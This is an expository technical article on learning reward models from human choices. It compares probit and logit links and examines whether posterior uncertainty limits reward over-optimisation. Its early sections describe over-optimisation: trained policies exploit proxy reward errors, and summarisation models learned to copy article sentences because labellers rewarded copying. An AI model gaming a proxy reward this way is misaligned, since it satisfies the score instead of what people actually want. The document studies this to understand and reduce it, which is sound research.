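# Probit and logit choice models for learning rewards from human preferences, and whether posterior uncertainty limits over-optimisation

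## How reward models are learned from choices and then over-optimised

A reward model is a program, trained on people's choices, that scores an AI system's responses. Given a prompt x and a response y, it returns a single number, r(x, y), which is higher for responses that people would be more likely to pick. Developers use reward models because much of what they want from a language model, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary, has no formula, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. Reward models are part of a wider technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides it into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

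### One prompt, from choice to policy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of the whole process on news summarisation. A small language model wrote four summaries of each article, and a paid labeller picked the best. The team asked labellers to choose because people struggled to score summaries consistently on an absolute scale, and offered four options because most of the labeller's effort goes into reading the article.

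The team then fitted the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that made the recorded picks as probable as possible. In their model, the probability that a person picks a given summary is e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four summaries. If the current rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −1, the probabilities are about 53, 20, 20 and 7 per cent. A pick of the last summary would change the fit much more than a pick of the first, because its predicted probability was much lower. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 5 to all four changes none of the probabilities. With two responses, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of a pick depends on the reward margin d, the difference between the two rewards. Lambert describes it as the most common kind of reward model. Labellers can also rank responses. For InstructGPT,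 the OpenAI model behind *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs.

The simplest way to use a reward model's scores is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model (in this role, the "policy") writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Without a constraint, this process can drift into incoherent text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, with weight β, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original one. The divergence is the average,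 over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy among the kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are still meaningful, and according to Lambert most RLHF systems still had such a penalty in 2026.

In an early sign of over-optimisation, trained summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, yet labellers preferred their summaries even to reference summaries written by humans. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model learned to reward copying itself as well as the qualities labellers were meant to judge, and training the policy against that reward model encouraged it to copy.

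### Noisy choices and uncertain rewards

People given the same options often choose differently. When the researchers on that project labelled the same four-way comparisons, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Any reward model needs some assumption about what causes this disagreement.

The usual choice model is a random utility model. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) dates its classical applications to the 1960s, in fields such as psychology and transport planning. Each option has a reward, and the person choosing adds a random amount to each reward and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose summary A has reward 1.0 and summary B has 0.6, and the random amounts on one occasion are −0.3 and +0.4. The totals are 0.7 and 1.0, so the labeller picks B, though they would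 pick A more often over many repetitions. How much more often depends on the distribution of the random amounts. Independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, gives the logit model, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-option case. Gaussian noise gives the probit model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. The function that turns a reward margin into a choice probability is called the link, so the logit model has a logit link and the probit model has a probit link.

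Maximum likelihood gives one best-fitting reward for each response, whereas Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution over possible rewards. The analysis starts with a prior, which is the probability of each possible reward before any labels arrive. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability of the observed choices under each possible reward, rescaled to sum to one. For example, suppose A's margin over B is either +1 or −1, with equal prior probability. Under the logit link, A has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen if the margin is +1 and a 27 per cent chance if it is −1. One choice of A raises the probability of the +1 margin from 50 to 73 per cent, and three in a row raise it to 95 per cent.

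The spread of the posterior measures epistemic uncertainty, which more labels could reduce. Label noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in people's choices that collecting more labels does not reduce. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 60 pick A. Under the logit link, the best estimate of the margin is 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.20. If 10,000 people make the comparison and the split is the same, the estimate is still 0.41 but the standard error drops to about 0.02. Epistemic uncertainty has fallen tenfold, but label noise has not changed, so the next person's choice is as hard to predict as before.

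The opposite case is a summary in rhyming verse, a form that no labeller ever saw. Readers might agree about it almost unanimously, but the reward model has no relevant labels and still returns a score that looks like any other. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that attach uncertainty to rewards, starts from the observation that standard reward models give point estimates and ignore the uncertainty that comes from using a finite dataset to learn about something as large as natural language. A predicted preference of 50 per cent can therefore mean either that ample evidence shows the responses to be equally good or that there is no evidence.

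### Proxy rewards and gold rewards

Optimisation favours the outputs that score highest, and some of those scores are the reward model's mistakes. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The learned score is a proxy reward for what people want, and over-optimisation means pushing it past the point where the real objective starts to fall. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at a subtly wrong task, and the improvement carries over to new prompts.

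Researchers had often seen over-optimisation but rarely measured it, because that takes a very large number of human judgements. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose scores served as the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. Because scoring a response with the gold model cost almost nothing, they could track both rewards during optimisation, and they found that the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

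To plot such a curve one needs a measure of how much optimisation has taken place, and the team used the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they computed it from a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If we rank every response the policy might produce by its proxy reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, a single draw lands uniformly on that scale and the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at position u. The average logarithm of that density over the best draws is the KL divergence from the original policy, and it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, which is why OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-n as suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

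*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which had circulated for years as an exact result, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above assumes that draws never repeat. If no single response has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for long texts and moderate n but can be serious for short answers.

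For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows the curve α√KL − β′·KL, where α and β′ are fitted constants (β′ is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty). The first term is the gain and the second is the damage, and the curve peaks where √KL equals α/(2β′). They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels both gave better gold rewards. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

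They expected the fall in gold reward to come mostly from responses unlike any in the training data, where the relation between proxy and gold no longer holds, but they did not test this directly. For example, a proxy trained only on cases in which longer answers were better may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Selecting on the proxy would then partly select for lucky noise, but if the gold reward and the noise had equal variance, each extra unit of proxy reward would still bring half a unit of gold on average. If they are right, the damage happens where labels are scarce, and a good posterior ought to be wide there.

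In these experiments, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL. The team warned that this result could depend on their training settings. KL is also not comparable between methods, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already reported this pattern with human judges.

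Because the gold reward is itself a model, this design cannot capture any gap between what a labeller picks and what the person actually wants, such as the copied sentences above. The labels also contained no noise. A larger rerun by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also tested noisy labels. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is open. Linear growth fitted badly. Their theory accordingly lets the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When they drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model, which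 reversed 33.6 per cent of them, the trend held with a slightly looser fit. So even with perfectly consistent labels there is a ceiling on what optimisation can safely gain, and more labels raise it slowly.

### Why the link and the posterior belong together

Since adding labels is such a slow remedy, another approach is for the reward model to identify where it lacks labels, so that the policy can avoid those places. This idea has some theoretical support. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses rewards that are linear in known features. Maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true parameters as labels accumulate, at least in the directions that the comparisons probe. Yet in some cases a policy that always takes the response with the highest estimated reward stays at least 0.1 short of the best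 achievable reward on average, however many labels it has. A pessimistic version, which marks down responses that the data represent poorly, closes the gap under certain assumptions about what the data cover. Experiments must determine whether an uncertainty penalty, an amount subtracted from a response's reward according to its posterior spread, does the same for a large neural reward model.

Whether we assume Gumbel or Gaussian noise may not matter for plain best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. If changing the link only stretched or squeezed the rewards, every selection would stay the same. With an uncertainty penalty, the noise assumption can matter because the order also depends on how large each response's posterior spread is relative to the differences in reward. The link affects that spread through the likelihood, the probability of each observed choice, which multiplies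 the prior. For example, a label that contradicts a large reward margin is much less probable under Gaussian noise than under Gumbel noise, so the same label changes the two posteriors by different amounts.

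## How the probit and logit links differ for two options

The probit and logit links come from the same calculation with different noise. If responses A and B have rewards r₁ and r₂, a labeller picks A when the noise in B's reward minus the noise in A's is less than the reward margin, d = r₁ − r₂. The link is the probability of this as a function of d.

### Deriving the two links

If the two amounts are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, their difference is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. This gives the probit link:

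P(labeller picks A) = Φ(d / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the same formula by treating each response's reward as a Gaussian random variable, instead of adding noise to a fixed reward. The simplest version uses the same standard deviation for every response, while others learn a separate one for each.

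The Gumbel case takes one more step. A Gumbel amount falls below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). Suppose A's random amount is x, and write t for e⁻ˣ. B loses if its own amount is below x + d, which has probability exp(−t·e⁻ᵈ). When x is Gumbel, t has an exponential distribution with density exp(−t), so averaging over every value that A's noise could take gives the logit link:

P(labeller picks A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) · exp(−t·e⁻ᵈ) dt = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) = σ(d)

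The Gumbel distribution is skewed, but the skew cancels when one option's error is subtracted from the other's. The difference follows a logistic distribution, which is symmetric like the normal but has heavier tails.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) offers one interpretation of the noise in choices between two pieces of text. In this interpretation, each labeller has a fixed bias for or against each response and would always give the same answer, so the randomness comes from which labeller is asked. The link then describes how biases vary across labellers, and its tail describes how many of them would reject a response that nearly everyone else prefers.

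Convenience has strongly influenced the choice of link. In a discussion of players' performance in games, Sun and colleagues attribute the use of the logistic form to its mathematical convenience and better empirical fit. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which is about matching users with language models, uses probit because it follows from Gaussian utilities and combines easily with a Gaussian process, a common prior over unknown functions. These reasons are not evidence about how people's judgements of text vary.

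### Putting the links on the same scale

Choices do not determine the unit of the rewards or their absolute level. Doubling every reward and every random amount changes no choice, so the modeller has to fix the unit by setting the size of the noise. The standard logit link gives the difference in noise a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, while the simplest probit link, Φ(d), sets it to 1. A reward margin of 1 therefore gives the higher-reward option a 73 per cent chance of being picked under logit and 84 per cent under probit. The two models may still predict the same choice probabilities for the labellers, because their rewards are in different units.

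A mismatch in scale can look like an error in the rewards. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) reports simulations in which fitting a standard logistic model to data with standard normal noise biased one item's estimated strength by more than 0.16. The same happened when the noise was logistic but had a different scale, so a mismatch in scale is enough to cause the bias.

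To compare only the shapes of the two curves, we can divide the margin by 1.702 in the probit formula. The curves then stay within one percentage point of each other at every margin. The table gives the chance of an upset, where the labeller picks the lower-reward response. It also gives the training loss on such a label, which is minus the natural logarithm of that chance.

| Margin d | Upset, logit | Upset, probit | Loss on an upset, logit | Loss on an upset, probit |
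|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.9% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 0.25% (1 in 400) | 0.021% (1 in 4,700) | 6.0 | 8.5 |

At a margin of 1, the two links give practically the same probabilities. At a margin of 6, A is almost certain to win under both, but an upset is nearly twelve times rarer under probit. The exact ratio depends on how we match the curves, though the probit tail is much thinner in every case. Matching their slopes at zero (dividing the margin by about 1.60) makes the probit upset a 1-in-12,000 event, and matching their variances (dividing by 1.81) makes it 1 in 2,100.

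### What one wrong label does to the fit

For large margins d, the logit loss on an upset is almost equal to d, so it grows linearly. The probit loss grows roughly as d²/5.8. At a margin of 10, the logit loss is about 10 and the probit loss is about 20.

The slope of the loss determines how hard a label pulls on the fit. Under logit, the pull of an upset is σ(d), which never exceeds 1. Under probit, it keeps growing with the margin, from 0.7 at a margin of 1 to 1.3 at 3 and 2.2 at 6. If a labeller clicks the wrong button on a pair with a margin of 6, that label pulls the margin down more than twice as hard in a probit fit as in a logit fit. Correct labels on similar pairs pull the other way, but each pulls very weakly because the model already gave it a high probability. Holding the margin at 6 against a single wrong label takes about 400 correct ones under logit and about 4,700 under probit.

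A large update from one mislabelled pair can also distort the scores of many other responses, because the reward model scores them all with the same weights. As Lambert describes, a reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a score.

Labelling slips limit the margins that either model can learn. If labellers press the wrong button 1 per cent of the time, the worse response will win 1 per cent of comparisons even for a pair on which everyone agrees. The best-fitting margin for such a pair is 4.6 under logit and 4.0 under probit, however much better the preferred response is.

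There is a simple reply to this worry, which is to put the slips into the model. Suppose a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, whatever the margin. If F(d) is the original link, the chance of a pick becomes

P(labeller picks A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·F(d)

With the flip rate ε fixed at 1 per cent, every label has a probability of at least 1 per cent, so its loss is at most 4.6. At a margin of 6, the pull of an upset falls to about 0.19 under logit and 0.05 under probit. Under either link, the label is now probably a slip, so it has little effect on the fit, especially with probit. Probit's sensitivity to wrong labels therefore comes from the bare link, and adding a fixed flip rate removes it.

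This protection requires choosing or estimating ε, and the model also discounts correct labels. If a reward model has wrongly given a bad response a lead of 6, each label that contradicts the mistake will barely reduce that lead.

Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listening tests with both sources of error to compare ways of choosing which pair to test next. They gave 8, 16 or 32 sounds true quality scores, added Gaussian noise to each judgement, and then flipped between 10 and 40 per cent of the outcomes at random. They fitted ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, with no term for the flips. Among the established methods, a Bayesian one that picks the pair expected to be most informative given the current posterior generally gave the most accurate scores. In the noisiest conditions, simpler methods that sort the sounds sometimes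 did better. Webb and Picinali suspect that noisy outcomes made the Bayesian method's predictions of how informative each pair would be less accurate. They did not test whether modelling the flips would have helped, but if their explanation is right, unmodelled flips are a particular problem for methods that rely on a posterior.

### Can choices show which link is right?

Comparisons of a single pair cannot distinguish the links. If 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, logit fits this exactly with a margin of 1.39 and probit with a margin of 1.43. Adding a third response, C, makes a test possible because margins must add up. If 80 per cent also prefer B to C, the margin between A and C is the sum of the other two, so logit predicts that 94.1 per cent will prefer A to C and probit predicts 95.4 per cent. Even if we knew the first two percentages exactly, it would take more than a thousand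 comparisons of A with C to tell these predictions apart with any confidence.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves a general version of this point. When the link is unknown, preferences alone determine the margins only up to an order-preserving transformation. But if there are at least three possible responses and the comparisons cover a rich enough range of margins, the requirement that margins add up rules out every transformation except a change of scale, so the data in principle determine the shape of the link.

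Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test the null hypothesis that one score per item, passed through a given link, reproduces all the pairwise probabilities. They split the comparisons for each pair into two halves and fit the scores to the first half by maximum likelihood. From the second half, they estimate the squared distance between the true and fitted probabilities, summed over all pairs. They then simulate many datasets from models that satisfy the hypothesis, and reject the model if its distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated distances.

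They also calculated how large a departure, measured roughly by the root-mean-square error in the pairwise probabilities, must be before any test can detect it reliably. If n items each meet every other item k times, this threshold is proportional to (nk)^(−1/2). For 20 items and 100 comparisons per pair, it is about 0.022 times an unspecified constant. The matched logit and probit curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, and refitting the scores would narrow the gap further, so even these 19,000 comparisons would probably be too few to distinguish them.

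Makur and Singh's experiments on real data are consistent with this. In one, the items were language models on the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models. They tested groups of the 5 to 21 most frequently compared models, repeating the test over many random splits of the data. For small groups, only about 10 per cent of the splits exceeded the threshold under either link. With 21 models, about 60 per cent did. They also tested results from the 12 NBA basketball teams with the most games since 2002. Both links fitted the first several seasons, but the test increasingly rejected both as they added more years.

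Since the logistic and Gaussian models passed and failed the same tests, the failures probably come from something they share. With 21 chatbots there are 210 pairwise probabilities, and each model has to reproduce them all from 20 free parameters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that any model of this kind implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the winner does in the more lopsided of those two match-ups. Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, break this rule under every link. A simpler explanation for the basketball result is that a team's strength changes over the years. Makur and Singh also recorded which chatbot's answer came first and which team played at home, so an advantage from answer order or playing venue would count against both models.

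None of this tests the tails, where the links differ most. The theory assumes that every probability stays away from 0 and 1, and the simulated thresholds came from models in which no item beats another more than 98 per cent of the time. The test also needs at least three comparisons of the same pair, but according to Sun and colleagues, each response in reward modelling typically appears in only one comparison.

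Another option is to learn the link from the data. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts with a logistic link, then alternates between fitting the scores and replacing the link with the best-fitting non-decreasing curve. On one season of Premier League football and one of Major League Baseball, this predicted results better than the fixed logistic link only when there was little training data. Yamasaki's simulations suggest that this gain arises because the standard model overfits. On a year of men's professional tennis, with 457 players, the method helped over a wider range of training sizes, possibly because the logistic shape was wrong. Yamasaki did not compare it with a Gaussian link, so these results are not evidence for probit.

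### When the order of responses is enough

The choice of link may be unimportant if the two are hard to distinguish from data. Sun and colleagues give an argument for this view that covers best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. A reward model for this purpose has to put the responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency, but does not have to predict how often people will prefer one response to another.

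It follows that Bradley-Terry should have no special status, and they tested it against a cruder method. This method labels the preferred response in each comparison a winner and the other a loser, then trains an ordinary classifier to predict which responses win. The classifier isn't given any information about which responses were paired. The reward is its output converted to log-odds.

The comparison by Sun and colleagues covered more than 12,000 training runs. They generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. Existing reward models supplied the gold scores. The researchers varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5 to 38 per cent, with mistakes more likely when two responses had similar gold scores. The reward models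 under test were small, either three-layer neural networks or, for one version of the classifier, decision trees, and took numerical summaries of the text as input. Each picked the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and the gold model scored the picks.

In the main comparison, where nearly 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, the classifiers generally chose better responses than Bradley-Terry, regardless of the number of labels. Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than about 10 per cent were wrong. The suggested explanation is that a response's overall chance of winning varies less than its chance against a particular opponent, so it is easier to learn from noisy labels.

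The labels in these runs came from a logistic function of the difference in gold scores, which is the noise Bradley-Terry assumes, up to a change of scale. Bradley-Terry therefore had the correct link, but it still performed worse in most conditions. For best-of-n with noisy labels, at least in small reward models, the correct link evidently mattered less than how easy the target was to learn.

However, the runs did not include a probit model, and the argument shows only that two reward models with the same order are equally good for best-of-n. Probit and logit might not produce the same order from a finite set of noisy labels, partly because wrong labels affect the two fits differently.

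Ranking the responses correctly is also not enough when the size of a reward affects the outcome, as it does with a KL penalty. The formula Kallus uses for the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses start out equally probable and β is 1, a reward margin of 3 gives the better one a probability of 95 per cent, and a margin of 6 gives it 99.8 per cent. Tuning β, or fixing the KL divergence in advance, corrects for a uniform change of scale such as this doubling, but not for a link that stretches some margins more than others.

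Kallus measured the effect in a simulation with ten possible responses and 1,000 labelled pairs per run. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model and assumes a logistic link. DPO did well when the true link was logistic and got steadily worse as the link moved away from that shape. A method that estimated the link from the data did best throughout. The alternative links were mixtures of two shifted logistic curves, which are almost flat around a margin of zero at the largest shifts. These links are much further from logistic than probit is, so the experiment shows that the link can matter to a trained policy, but it does not show that the choice between logit and probit matters.

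An uncertainty penalty also depends on magnitudes, so even a change of units can alter which response it favours. Suppose a probit model with a noise standard deviation of 1 gives response A a reward of 3.0 with a posterior standard deviation of 1.0, and response B a reward of 2.5 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.2. If the penalty is 0.4 times the variance, the penalised rewards are 2.60 and 2.48, so A wins. Converting to logit units multiplies the rewards and standard deviations by about 1.7, and the variances by about 2.9. With the same penalty weight, A now scores 3.9 and B scores 4.2, so B wins, although the labellers and the evidence are the same. Retuning the weight would fix this, and a penalty based on the standard deviation would avoid it, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor as the reward. Neither remedy removes the disagreement between the two links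 at large margins, where no single conversion factor makes them match.

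## How the models treat choices among three or more responses

With two responses, Gumbel and Gaussian noise give almost the same choice probabilities. With three or more, it also matters whether the noise on different responses is independent. Often it isn't, because a labeller who dislikes bullet points, for example, will mark down every bulleted answer in the set. A probit model can include this correlation, which the standard logit model can't, but it takes more computation.

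### Choice probabilities for K responses

Suppose a labeller picks the best of K responses with rewards r₁, …, r_K. Independent Gumbel noise gives the formula from the earlier example with four summaries. Economists call it multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax:

P(labeller picks i) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)]

It takes K exponentials and one sum. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of picks. The labeller picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

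P(1 first, 2 second, …, K last) = ∏ₖ₌₁ᴷ⁻¹ exp(rₖ) / [exp(rₖ) + … + exp(r_K)]

For summaries with rewards 1, 0, 0 and −1, the chance of a ranking in that order is 0.53 × 0.42 × 0.73, or about 16 per cent. Computing the probability of a ranking takes little more work than computing that of a single pick, because each denominator is the previous one with a term removed.

For independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, we can start by fixing the noise on response i at some value z. Response j then loses to i if its own noise is below z + rᵢ − rⱼ, which has probability Φ(z + rᵢ − rⱼ). Independence lets us multiply these probabilities, and averaging over z gives

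P(labeller picks i) = ∫ φ(z) ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ Φ(z + rᵢ − rⱼ) dz

where φ is the standard normal density. This integral usually has no closed form, but it has only one dimension, so a weighted sum over a few dozen values of z is accurate enough. With 30 values and nine responses, that means 240 evaluations of Φ. The probability of a full ranking also reduces to a chain of one-dimensional integrals.

Correlated probit drops the independence assumption. Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, a set of lecture slides, writes the noise on all the options as one Gaussian vector with a covariance matrix Ω. The diagonal entries are the variances, and the other entries describe how the noise on each pair of responses moves together. Response i wins if its total exceeds each of the other K − 1 totals. The K − 1 differences are jointly Gaussian, with means rᵢ − rⱼ and covariances

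Cov(difference from j, difference from k) = Ωᵢᵢ − Ωᵢⱼ − Ωᵢₖ + Ωⱼₖ

In a probit model, the probability of choosing one response from K is the chance that its noisy reward exceeds each of the other K − 1. Computing this generally requires an integral in K − 1 dimensions. A grid with 30 points per dimension would need more than 600 billion points for nine responses, so simulation is more practical. Drawing 10,000 noise vectors and counting how often the response has the highest noisy reward estimates a probability near one half with a standard error of half a percentage point. This count changes in jumps as the rewards change, so fitting a reward model by gradient descent needs a smoother simulation method.

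### Two near-copies and a different response

In a logit model, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(r_A − r_B), whatever else is in the set, because the softmax denominator cancels. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its weakness with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should leave "dog" with half the picks, but a logit model with equal rewards reduces its share to a third.

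An example with two near-copies, A and A′, and a different response, B, shows the effect of correlated noise. All three have the same mean reward and a noise variance of 1. The noise on A and A′ has correlation ρ, and the noise on B is independent of both.

B wins if B's total minus A's and B's total minus A′'s are both positive. Each difference has mean 0 and variance 2. Their covariance is 1 + ρ, where the 1 comes from B's noise, which appears in both differences, and the ρ from the noise that A and A′ share. Their correlation is therefore (1 + ρ)/2.

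For two Gaussian variables with mean 0 and correlation c, the chance that both are positive has a closed form. A linear change of coordinates makes the variables independent with equal variances, so that every direction in the plane is equally likely. The same change turns the region where both variables are positive into a wedge with angle π/2 + arcsin(c). Dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives

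P(labeller picks B) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

At ρ = 0, B's chance is 1/3, as in the logit model. It rises to 0.385 at ρ = 0.5, 0.449 at ρ = 0.9, 0.484 at ρ = 0.99 and 1/2 at ρ = 1, when A and A′ are effectively one response. The rise is steep near ρ = 1 because the labeller compares B with whichever of A and A′ happens to seem better, and even a small independent part in their noise gives that one a slight advantage over B.

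If the three rewards are equal and the noise is independent and identically distributed across responses, B is chosen with probability 1/3 by symmetry, whether the noise is Gumbel, Gaussian or any other continuous distribution. The model can represent the similarity between A and A′ only through the covariance of the noise. Whether that covariance can be estimated from choice data is a separate question.

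### When independent noise must be Gumbel

Independent Gaussian noise fails on near-copies even though it does not satisfy IIA exactly. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed IIA in 1959 as part of his "choice axiom", and two other researchers had shown that Gumbel noise satisfies it. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, worked out whether any other distribution does when each option's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution and the options differ only in their rewards.

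When an experiment includes only pairs, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) only requires the difference between two noise terms to be logistic. Some distributions other than the Gumbel also meet this requirement, although Yellott found them unappealing as models of choice. The Gumbel is the only distribution that satisfies IIA in experiments with both pairs and triples.

Independent probit breaks IIA when the rewards differ. If A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, the odds of A over B are 3.2 to 1 when they are the only options. Adding a third response with reward 0 raises those odds to 3.5 to 1. This increase does not depend on how similar the responses are.

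Yellott also showed that a weaker condition than IIA leads to the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a person can choose coffee, tea or milk, and then the host replaces each drink with k identical cups of it. The total chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent noise of the same kind, only the Gumbel model guarantees this, because the largest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted upwards by a constant. The largest of k Gaussian draws varies less than a single draw, so extra cups make the person choose the better drink more often. With two drinks and a reward margin of 1, independent probit gives the better drink a 76 per cent chance when there is one cup of each, and 89 per cent when there are ten. A correlated probit that gives identical cups the same noise keeps the chance the same however many cups there are.

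Yellott also conjectured more broadly that choices among pairs and triples would identify any noise distribution, up to shifts and changes of scale. He later disproved this with two different noise distributions that give the same predictions for every set of up to three options. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* extends this result by showing that, for any n, some pairs of models agree on all sets of up to n options but disagree on sets of n + 1. The Gumbel result still holds, because it relies on a property of the Gumbel distribution that the counterexamples lack.

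### What IIA does to training

Xu and colleagues examined how IIA affects the training methods of 2023. Their simulations used two kinds of message. Sixty per cent of people liked only the first kind, 40 per cent liked only the second, and nobody preferred one message to another of the same kind. The starting language model wrote the first kind 80 per cent of the time.

They tested standard RLHF, which uses a logit reward model, and DPO, which uses no separate reward model. With enough data from choices between two messages, both methods produced a policy that wrote the popular kind of message, but with choices among larger sets of messages, both produced one that almost always wrote the unpopular kind.

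The explanation is that popular messages compete with one another. If a set contains two popular messages and one unpopular one, the picks split 30, 30 and 40 per cent. A softmax can match these shares only by giving the unpopular message a higher reward, by log(4/3), or 0.29. In general, the logit model favours the popular kind only if people pick it more often than its share of the options. In sets of K messages that contain both kinds, that share averages

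(ζ − ζᴷ) / (1 − ζᴷ − (1 − ζ)ᴷ)

where ζ is the starting model's probability of writing the popular kind. At ζ = 0.8 and K = 4, the share is 66 per cent, so a kind that wins 60 per cent of the time looks worse than average. At K = 2 it is exactly one half for every ζ, and any majority is enough. This is why a reward model fitted to pairs suffers less: a set with one message of each kind has no near-copy to divide the vote. It also means that with larger sets, a starting model that already writes mostly popular messages makes the problem worse.

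Two other methods failed even on pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to produce each kind of message as often as people prefer it, and uses the logarithm of a message's probability as its reward. If there are 10 popular messages and 100 unpopular ones, matching a 60–40 split between one message of each kind requires each popular message to be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. The popular messages then have a total probability of 15/115, or 13 per cent, instead of the intended 60. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has the same fault because it also compares the probabilities of whole messages. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers, because a long answer has many more possible wordings than a short one.

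The simulations assume that readers are completely indifferent between messages of the same kind, which real readers rarely are. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with real text, though for only one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers and was told to prefer a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent of the time. One training set had 800 pairs, each with one short and one informative answer, and the other had 800 sets of four, each with one short answer and three informative ones. In both, the simulated labellers picked an informative answer about 70 per cent of the time.

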